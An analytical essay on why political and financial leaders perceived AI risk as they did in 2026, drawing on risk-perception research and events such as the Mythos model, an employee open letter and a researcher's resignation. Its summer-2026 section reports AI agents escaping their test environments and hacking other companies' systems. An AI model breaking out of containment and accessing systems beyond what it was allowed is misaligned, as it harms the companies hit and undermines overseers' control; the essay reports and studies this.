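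They responded quickly. A week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of several technology companies about AI security, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street leaders to the Treasury, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Most of the finance ministers and central bankers who met in Washington the following week had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and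 government debt, but Mythos dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

It probably helped that they already knew this type of danger. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said cyber risk had been the bank's biggest risk "for years", as Fortune (2026) reported. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said regulators were "not starting from scratch". Banks had staff, budgets and supervisors for cyberattacks, but have nothing comparable for a loss of control over AI. Financial leaders' alarm in April is therefore good evidence that a warning about AI can move them, but weak evidence that they worry about the deaths of millions.

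The limited release also allows a rough comparison between bankers whose firms had the model and those who knew it only from descriptions. Dimon, whose bank had the model, said that it "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Ted Pick, the head of Morgan Stanley, was also testing it and called AI "our friend". A senior European banker without access said that the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, but that it was too early to know. So access didn't consistently alarm or reassure people. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic chose who received the model and a few public remarks may not reflect what these bankers thought in private.

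Institutions described the risk differently. Anthropic wrote of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". On 14 April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). Eight days later, a group convened by the Bank said that the financial industry was "prepared" and mentioned "opportunities for growth", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Yet British banks still could not use Mythos to check their systems on 29 May, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. The group's confidence was therefore not based on testing with the model, though it may have had other good reasons, such as years of planning for cyberattacks.

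American policy also changed, though less than first seemed likely. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow progress. On 21 May, President Trump indefinitely postponed an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit models for testing before release, telling reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* called the order he eventually issued "light-touch", and Lawfare called its vetting provision "conspicuously hands-off".

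### Summer 2026: incidents without a catastrophe

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments during cybersecurity tests and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. This time leaders had actual events to judge. Kasperson and colleagues would expect such events to have high signal value, because the technology is new and people could easily conclude that its managers were not in control.

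Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the White House at first only monitored the situation. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* later described how both parties criticized the administration's "limited response". The same administration had brought bank chiefs to the Treasury over a description of Mythos, yet it reacted less to real break-ins. Weber's argument would suggest the reverse. Perhaps the administration reacted more to Mythos because it threatened the banks, for which Bessent was directly responsible.

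On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Bills usually take a while to draft, so the sponsors may have had the idea before the hack gave them an occasion to propose it.

On 10 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that the senators were also responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had announced that he was resigning because AI companies were not acting responsibly. Kasperson and colleagues had listed resignations "in conscience" among events with a potentially high signal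 value, because people may infer that managers are hiding a danger. The investigation began at least seven weeks after the break-in became public but only two days after Coxon's announcement, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the break-in alone.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senator Andy Kim worried that companies might never report many such incidents. If so, legislators are in a worse position than the students in Haifa, who drew their samples at random.

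The senators who spoke about China disagreed on what to do. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if America did. Gary Peters saw policymakers caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. The incidents had given them a common subject, but they disagreed mostly about how Beijing would behave, and the break-ins gave no evidence of that.

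### Who changed their mind?

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* argued in May that the administration had "come to realize" that concerns about AI safety were more than hand-wringing. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compared officials' earlier statements with their new interest in vetting models. That is good evidence that policy changed, but he inferred the change in belief. Documenting a change of mind would require the same person to express different views before and after, and preferably to explain why.

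| Politician | Before | Later in 2026 | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future | Reportedly questioned company heads about AI security | More attention to cyber risk |
| Donald Trump | Revoked Biden's order on safety testing | Postponed a voluntary testing order, then issued a light one | A partial return to testing |
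| Ted Cruz | Wanted federal law to override state AI laws | Spoke of "very real downside risks" after Mythos, and still wanted to override state laws | None in policy |
| Josh Hawley | Had sponsored a bill on federal evaluation of AI risks | Investigated OpenAI and chaired a hearing | More action on an existing concern |

None of the four publicly said he had raised his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The clearest self-reports of changed views come from the national security practitioners surveyed by IST, many of whom said they had revised their predictions in the previous few months. The survey closed before the summer incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused those revisions, though its lead author was sure they would have influenced the results.

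Staff changes could explain some of the White House's shift, even if no one changed their mind. David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as the White House's AI adviser, left in late March, and Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles took over much of his role, according to Tech Brew. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles was receptive to Bessent's concerns about Mythos and the financial sector. Sacks left before Anthropic announced Mythos, so policy might have shifted somewhat even without the model.

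Or the leaders may have been responding to good evidence. *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, from Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking, considers whether Anthropic's warnings were marketing, since calling a model dangerous also implies that it is effective, but concludes from several pieces of evidence that the alarm was justified. American banks could check the claims on their own systems. Platformer reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. An official who learned that a model could find thousands of serious flaws should have raised her estimate of cyber risk, regardless of how vivid the news coverage was.

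The reactions in April fit this explanation fairly well, because officials worried mainly about cyberattacks, the danger for which they had new evidence. But availability could have produced the same alarm. The two explanations differ mostly in how long the concern should last. If it rests on easily recalled news, it should fade as the coverage does, but if it rests on evidence, it should last until someone repairs the flaws or shows that the claims were wrong. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same officials the same questions before an incident, just after it and a year later.

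## Affect: how liking a technology lowers its perceived risk

When the head of Morgan Stanley called AI "our friend" in spring 2026, he expressed liking for it but didn't say how likely he thought any disaster was. Psychologists call this kind of reaction affect. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a feeling of "goodness" or "badness", conscious or not, that marks something as positive or negative. It arises quickly and automatically, as when someone reads the word "treasure". People who feel good about a technology tend to judge it as safer.

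### Feeling and dread

Questionnaires about dread mostly measure things other than feelings. Only one of the nine scales in the 1978 study measured a gut reaction. A person can answer the other questions that make up the dread dimension, such as whether a hazard is fatal, without feeling anything.

Researchers disagree about what the dread dimension captures. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, think it reflects an emotional evaluation more than a reasoned one. Griffiths (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Judging dread*, tested this by giving some of 1,838 respondents from 28 countries an emotionally worded questionnaire and others a neutral one. Emotion was linked mainly to ratings of personal control and voluntary choice, while estimates of the harm's severity did not change. Griffiths concluded that the dread dimension is primarily an unemotional measure of severity.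 If so, a minister could give human extinction the highest scores for fatality and number of deaths and still feel calm about it.

### Why useful things look safe

People who judge a technology to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. For example, they see smoking and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and antibiotics as useful and not very risky. This pattern had puzzled risk researchers since the 1970s. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that it held on two different measures and was linked to people's overall evaluation of each technology.

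This pattern is strange because risks and benefits are different things. The fun of roller skating, for example, has little to do with the chance of hitting a car. In the world as a whole, risks and benefits probably rise together, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. This mental shortcut, the affect heuristic, takes less effort than weighing pros and cons. A rival explanation was that people reason carefully but report the net risk, after subtracting benefits. They might do this when asked about the risk of vaccines, for example. The researchers ran two experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

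In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds per item before the computer began to beep. Hurrying leaves less time for reasoning, so it should strengthen the negative link between perceived risk and benefit if that link comes from affect. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. This is weak evidence, because the difference only approached significance in a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.1.

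The same data support the affect heuristic more strongly when the comparison is between students judging the same item. The average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was then −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and time pressure made the correlation more negative for 19 of the 23 items. This comparison matters more for explaining why leaders disagree. Dread is weakest at explaining why two people see the same hazard differently, whereas the affect heuristic predicts that the person who likes it more will see less risk. Even so, the correlation without time pressure was very weak, and most decisions about AI policy allow more time than the five seconds students had under time pressure.

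In the second experiment, just over 200 Oregon undergraduates rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After students read about nuclear power's good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not discussed benefits. But the texts changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as predicted, in 45 percent of cases, did not change in 31 percent, and moved in the same direction in 23 percent.

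In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the link again in all but one condition.

| Message of the text | Rating the text did not address | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
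| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 (the heuristic predicts a rise) |

Learning that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it was riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that this information may not stir much feeling, or that people may sense that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. They also stress that neither their experiment nor the original showed that affect causes the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Some participants may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

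A manager's report on how many hours AI has saved is similar to the high-benefit text. If an executive reacts to it as the participants did, AI will seem slightly safer to her, although the report contains nothing about safety. The experiments don't show whether this effect accumulates over dozens of reports. They do suggest that a failed AI project would make AI seem less useful to her but not more dangerous.

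### Why feelings about extinction are hard to predict

In the affect heuristic, feelings are an input to judgement. Loewenstein and colleagues' risk-as-feelings hypothesis adds that a person's feelings about a risk can diverge from her judgement of it, and that when they do, the feelings often determine how she behaves. These feelings are the worry or fear she has while deciding, not the regret she expects to feel if things go badly. For example, many people are afraid of plane crashes that they know are very unlikely, but have little fear of car accidents, which are more likely.

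Some of the evidence comes from a card game devised by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. Players drew from four decks. Two paid $100 a card but contained occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would lose money. The other two paid $50 and were safer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex reportedly understood the game and wanted to win, but they went back to the losing decks sooner than other players did and often went bankrupt. Before drawing from a risky deck, the other players showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, but the patients did not. Knowing about the danger was apparently not enough to make them avoid it. But fear is not always a good guide. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that if the risky decks had paid better on average, the patients would have won more than the frightened players.

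Feelings about an outcome depend heavily on how vividly someone can imagine it, how soon it might happen and whether they have experienced anything like it. These feelings respond very little to changes in probability, a pattern called probability neglect, so a vivid danger can be alarming even when the chance of it is tiny.

Very large death tolls can numb people, because each additional death adds less feeling than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that feeling grew with the square root of the number of deaths. Human extinction, with 8 billion deaths, would then feel about 89 times as bad as a million deaths, although it would kill 8,000 times as many people.

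Probability neglect can make people more alarmed about extinction, while numbing can make them less alarmed. A senator who can picture the end of humanity might be as frightened by a 0.1 percent chance of it as by a 10 percent chance. A colleague to whom 8 billion deaths is only a number might feel almost nothing, even if convinced that the chance is 10 percent, because probability has so little influence on feeling. Both senators are relying on affect but only one is alarmed, so knowing that someone relies on affect isn't enough to predict whether they will be alarmed. This is one reason to test fear appeals before relying on them.

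Officials also make most of their decisions on other people's behalf. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which more anxious people made more cautious choices for themselves but not for someone else. A minister who is privately frightened of AI may therefore be no more cautious when she makes policy, although she too would die in an extinction.

### AI academics and the German public

The survey by Brauner and colleagues allows a test of these ideas on AI, because the academics and members of the German public rated each scenario's risk and benefit separately. All the scenarios concerned the next ten years.

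| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | AI academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

The academics saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did, though Brauner and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as generally small. Within both groups, people who saw more benefit tended to see less risk, as the affect heuristic predicts. The correlation was −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the academics. It may have been weaker among the academics because they knew enough about particular uses of AI to judge risk and benefit separately.

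The researchers then estimated how much each rating contributed to people's overall judgement of AI. Ten extra points of benefit raised overall value by about 6 points among the academics and 7 among the public. Ten extra points of risk lowered it by about 2 points among the academics and 3.6 among the public. So the groups differed mainly in how much weight they gave to risk. Neither weighting is wrong in itself, because there is no agreed rate for trading benefit against risk.

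The answers were probably quick reactions. The median participant finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of 75 ratings, not much more than the hurried students in Australia had. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures affective reactions more than careful thought. The risk question asked about danger to the participant personally, and the researchers dropped a separate question about danger to society because the answers to the two were so similar.

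The ratings of individual scenarios are a reason not to apply probability neglect too readily. The academics gave "AI destroys humanity" an average risk rating of 31, compared with 74 for AI that "knows everything about me". The public rated them 42 and 61. Extinction may have scored lower because of numbing, but both groups also thought it much less likely than the loss of privacy, and likelihood is a legitimate part of risk. If participants had ignored probability, extinction would presumably have ranked near the top. This comparison of two scenarios is only suggestive, because the academics who thought AI developments more likely did not, on average, rate them as riskier.

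### What this suggests about leaders

An executive whose company sells AI resembles the academics in some ways. She works with the technology and probably sees its benefits first, in revenue and in her engineers' demonstrations. A minister whose growth forecasts depend on AI may be in a similar position. If they judge AI as the academics did, they will tend to see less risk than the public does and give less weight to the risk they do see.

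However, the survey is not direct evidence about executives or policymakers. An academic may like AI because it is interesting, while an executive may like it because it has made her rich. Her financial interest could make AI feel good to her, and so seem safer. It could also give her a reason to tell investors that AI is safe while privately doubting it, in which case affect would not explain what she says. Perceived risk may also come first, if people who thought AI was dangerous stayed out of the industry. Polls of chief executives, such as Yale's, record what they say about catastrophe but not how much they like AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure liking, financial interest and perceived risk in the same executives, preferably starting before they joined the industry.

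### When benefit and danger both seem enormous

Some people think AI could both bring enormous benefits and cause a catastrophe. The AI executives who urged governments in September 2026 to impose restraint run companies that depend on the promise of those benefits. The affect heuristic predicts that people who hold both views are unusual, because someone who likes AI that much would tend to see less danger in it.

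The heuristic describes a tendency, so a few prominent exceptions do not refute it. Even among the Australian students, five of the 54 showed no negative link between risk and benefit. A representative survey finding that most AI leaders rated both very high would be a more serious problem for the heuristic.

The exceptions probably mark a limit of the affect heuristic. In the nuclear power experiment, a text about reactor safety contained no information about how much electricity reactors produce. With AI, benefit and danger both depend largely on capability. Mythos's skill at finding software flaws made it useful to a bank's security team and would have made it useful to a criminal. Someone who learns that a model is more capable than she thought therefore has a good reason to raise her ratings of both its benefit and its risk.

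A person can rate both the risk and the benefit of AI as enormous and still favour it. A risk of +100 and a benefit of +100 give an overall value of +33 with the academics' weights from the German survey and +31 with the public's. This calculation applies average weights to a case far more extreme than the averages they came from. It also treats extinction as a harm that a large enough benefit could outweigh, although nobody would be alive to receive it.

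Alternatively, the person's feelings may not match her stated belief. She may say that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent because she finds the argument convincing, yet feel mostly excited about AI. She would then resemble the patients who understood the card game but kept drawing from the losing decks. If the risk-as-feelings hypothesis is right, her excitement would influence her actions more than her estimate would. But continuing to build AI would not prove that she feels this way, because she might be deeply worried and expect a less careful competitor to take her place if she stopped.

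Researchers could test for such a separation using the Australian method. They could ask her to rate AI's danger and benefit with no time limit, and later ask again with five seconds for each answer. If her danger rating fell sharply under time pressure, her stated belief would probably depend on reasoning that her feelings did not support. If both ratings stayed high, she would be an exception to the affect heuristic.

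## Trust and the person who gives the warning

A minister who hears that AI could kill millions of people cannot test the claim herself. She can only judge whether the person making it understands the technology and means what he says, and what he stands to gain. Risk researchers study such judgements as questions of trust, the willingness to rely on someone's word or on their management of a risk.

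Trust seems to matter most when people know little about a hazard. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 people to judge the risks and benefits of various hazards and say how much they trusted the authorities managing them. Greater trust went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit, but only for hazards participants knew little about. The study was small, and perceived risk could also influence trust, since someone who already thinks reactors are safe has a reason to trust the people who run them.

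According to Pauer's (2024) summary of this research, people who feel ignorant about a risk compensate by relying on the opinions of others they trust. People who know little but feel well informed may not do this. For example, a chief executive may feel well informed because she uses an AI assistant every day, and see no need for an expert, even though using it has taught her nothing about the risk of losing control of AI.

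### Competence, honesty and shared values

*Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021) argues that researchers should ask what form of trust people rely on, not only whether trust is important. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) lists 16 qualities that earlier studies had linked to trust, but reports that most reduce to two or three. People trust someone who seems to know the subject, to be open about it and to care about the public's safety. The last of these is close to what other researchers call shared values.

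In two postal surveys by the same psychologists, one about mobile phones and the other about contaminated land, the public trusted scientists and doctors most, apart from friends and family. People trusted business and national government much less. Industry and politicians tend to score worst on care and honesty rather than knowledge. An AI company's chief scientist is both a scientist and a businessman, so listeners could reasonably see him as either, though he probably looks more like a scientist if he resigns.

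AI companies also manage the danger they warn of, though these two roles are usually separate. Doubts about a company can therefore make a listener less worried if she is thinking of its warnings, or more worried if she is thinking of how it manages the danger.

| What she doubts | Why she might discount its warnings | Why she might discount its promises of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It can't predict what future models will do | It can't control them |
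| Honesty | It exaggerates to impress investors | It hides its failures |
| Shared values | It wants rules that hurt its rivals | It puts profit before safety |

Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who had more trust in the managers of a hazard perceived less risk. More trust in someone who warns about a hazard should instead increase perceived risk. Because AI companies both manage AI risk and warn about it, a poll that finds low trust in them is consistent with either alarm or indifference.

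### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The best-known claim about trust in risk research is that people lose it faster than they gain it. Paul Slovic called trust "fragile" in an influential article, *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993). He and his colleagues had given people 45 statements about how a nuclear power plant was managed, for example that record keeping was good or that officials had lied to the government, and asked how each would change their trust. Eiser and White later reanalysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by 3.07.

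Slovic's explanation was partly that bad news usually comes as a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is vague. A reactor that runs safely for a day produces no event. He also thought that people in a participatory democracy see a lot of conflict over risks, which technological and social changes turn into distrust. He thought the public's hostility to risk managers did not come from ignorance or irrationality.

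Later studies make the asymmetry look less general. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had the larger effect. But people who already dislike an industry may find bad news about it more believable. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that initial trust affected how people took new information about the nuclear industry and the food supply. Eiser and White describe a direct test in which participants read about the same 12 events, half of them good and half bad, set either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news counted for more than good news in the nuclear case and for less in the pharmaceutical case.

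If this holds for AI, a break-in by an AI agent should only slightly reduce trust in a company among leaders who already admire it, and reduce it much more among those who don't. One survey that Eiser and White report asked people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster and questioned them again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones.

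Leaders might also lose trust in someone whose warning turns out to be wrong, though being open about the mistake may prevent this. In another of Eiser and White's experiments, participants read about nuclear managers who had correctly detected a danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that all was well. The managers were open about what had happened in half the cases. Openly admitted false alarms raised trust, and did so more than openly reported real dangers. Missing a danger and concealing it lowered trust the most.

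That looks encouraging for anyone who warns about AI, but the comparison has limits. The managers had shut down their own plant at their own cost, and everyone soon learned that the alarm was false. A warning about human extinction within ten years could remain unresolved for ten years. Eiser and White also tested only single false alarms, and they expected people to be much less tolerant of several in a row.

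They also found that lasting policies increased trust more than single good deeds did, by an average of 1.69 points compared with 0.83 on a scale that ran to 3. In Slovic's original study, the good news that increased trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. An AI company might therefore gain more of officials' trust by giving an outsider the power to stop it than by publishing a reassuring test result, though participants in these studies were not judging AI companies.

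### The warnings of July and September 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of several rival AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities growing faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" progress.

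The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) described it in early August. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI supported the idea in a statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the industry might have to slow down to let society prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

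Signing required fairly little commitment. The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause. Anthropic employees who signed were also agreeing with their own chief executive. The number of signatures does not measure the share of employees who agreed, since some may have refused to sign and others may never have seen the letter. It is better evidence that employees at rival companies shared the concern. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the consensus was striking because the industry has so many "bitter rivalries".

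Jacob Coxon's warning was much blunter. On 8 September, the 27-year-old researcher announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

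The next day Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Other researchers had resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably with their shares. Coxon, however, had been at Anthropic for only four months and still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

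Several colleagues agreed with Coxon in public while keeping their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, but added that Anthropic was "trying its best". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes even Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and points out that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

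These statements from people who build AI are strong evidence for Coxon's claim that such people believe it could kill everyone, but weaker evidence that they are right. Their estimates also don't quite match his timing, since a 10 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

### What does a company gain from alarm?

One reason to believe these warnings is that they seem to go against the interests of the people giving them. Eiser and White point out that people expect a company to play down the dangers of whatever it profits from. A warning from the company is therefore surprising, and a listener may infer that the concern behind it is real. Saying that its product might kill everyone could frighten customers and invite regulation. Rivals also have good reason to contradict such a warning, but in 2026 they mostly agreed. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound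 the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and that OpenAI's spokesperson said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, which makes it harder to dismiss as advertising.

Sceptics reply that alarm may be in the companies' interest. A model powerful enough to endanger humanity is presumably worth a great deal to a bank or an army. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which needed capital and were preparing to sell shares to the public, had treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought their calls for caution were meant to please investors and would help them shut out smaller competitors. "They're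 creating a wall or a moat," he said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026).

Rules could make it even harder for small companies to compete with large ones. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Suppose that testing a model to a legal standard costs $50 million. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year, but all the revenue of one earning $50 million. A large company might therefore benefit from the rule despite having to obey it too. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has since dismissed calls for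 a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Companies may be more comfortable discussing extinction than surveillance or hacking because they can't be sued over a harm that hasn't happened.

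The sceptics' case is strongest against statements by companies and their chief executives, and weaker against those by employees who lose money by speaking. Coxon still holds some OpenAI shares, and his posts also put those at risk if alarm frightens investors, but may have made them more valuable if alarm advertises the power of AI. Critics have interests too, since venture capitalists who back young companies may lose from rules that favour large ones.

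A company could also believe its warning and profit from it. A selfish motive makes the warning less informative, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. A testing rule might both reduce the danger and shut out a competitor, so an official who finds a selfish motive still has to ask whether the rule would work.

### How far should a warning move a listener?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes that last point more precise. What matters is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. This number is the likelihood ratio, and

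odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI companies are heading for a loss of control. She thinks a chief executive would be 90 percent likely to issue a warning if the danger were real, but 60 percent likely even if it weren't, because alarm can be good for business. By her estimate, a warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one raises her odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent.

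She then considers a particular researcher who would have to give up his shares. She thinks there is a 6 percent chance that he would resign in alarm if the danger were real and a 1 percent chance if it weren't. The ratio is now 6, so if she hears only that he has resigned, her estimate should rise from 10 percent to 40 percent. In 1,000 imaginary cases, the danger is real in 100, and he resigns in 6 of those. He also resigns in 9 of the 900 safe cases, so the danger is real in 6 of the 15 cases where he resigns, or 40 percent.

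If she thought the chief executive would issue the same warning whatever the facts, her estimate would stay at 10 percent. It would fall only if she thought the warning more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one. She might think so if she expected a sincerely worried company to stop building AI rather than issue warnings.

A serious objection to the figure of 40 percent is that the official heard about Coxon because he resigned, rather than picking him in advance and waiting to see what he would do. AI companies employ thousands of people. Suppose there are 3,000 employees, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of resigning in alarm within a year if the danger isn't real. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. If the danger is real and each employee is six times as likely to resign, the chance is practically 100 percent. The ratio of these two chances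 is only about 1.05, so learning that somebody resigned in alarm moves the official from 10 percent to 10.5 percent.

She would learn much more from a full count of resignations. With these numbers, she should expect about 3 if the danger isn't real and about 18 if it is. Nine or more should make her more confident that the danger is real, and eight or fewer should make her less confident. But she has no such count, because she hears mainly about resignations that attract attention. By 13 September, according to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts announcing his resignation from OpenAI.

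The colleagues who agreed with Coxon add some evidence, but less than the same number of independent people would. If each of two colleagues' statements has a ratio of 2 and the two reached their views independently, together they would move the official from 10 percent to about 31 percent. If both had merely read the same internal memo, the second statement would add nothing and she should stop at 18 percent. Hubinger and Marks work at the same company and presumably share much of their evidence. Anthropic also has a reputation for caution, so it may attract people who were already worried. The July letter is better evidence in that respect because its signatories came from competing companies, though they made a milder claim.

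### How legislators responded

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's posts. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Democratic Senator Mark Kelly said Washington "needs to wake up" and that Republican Senator Ted Cruz pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

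President Trump told reporters he had no such concerns and later dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Republican House leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent.

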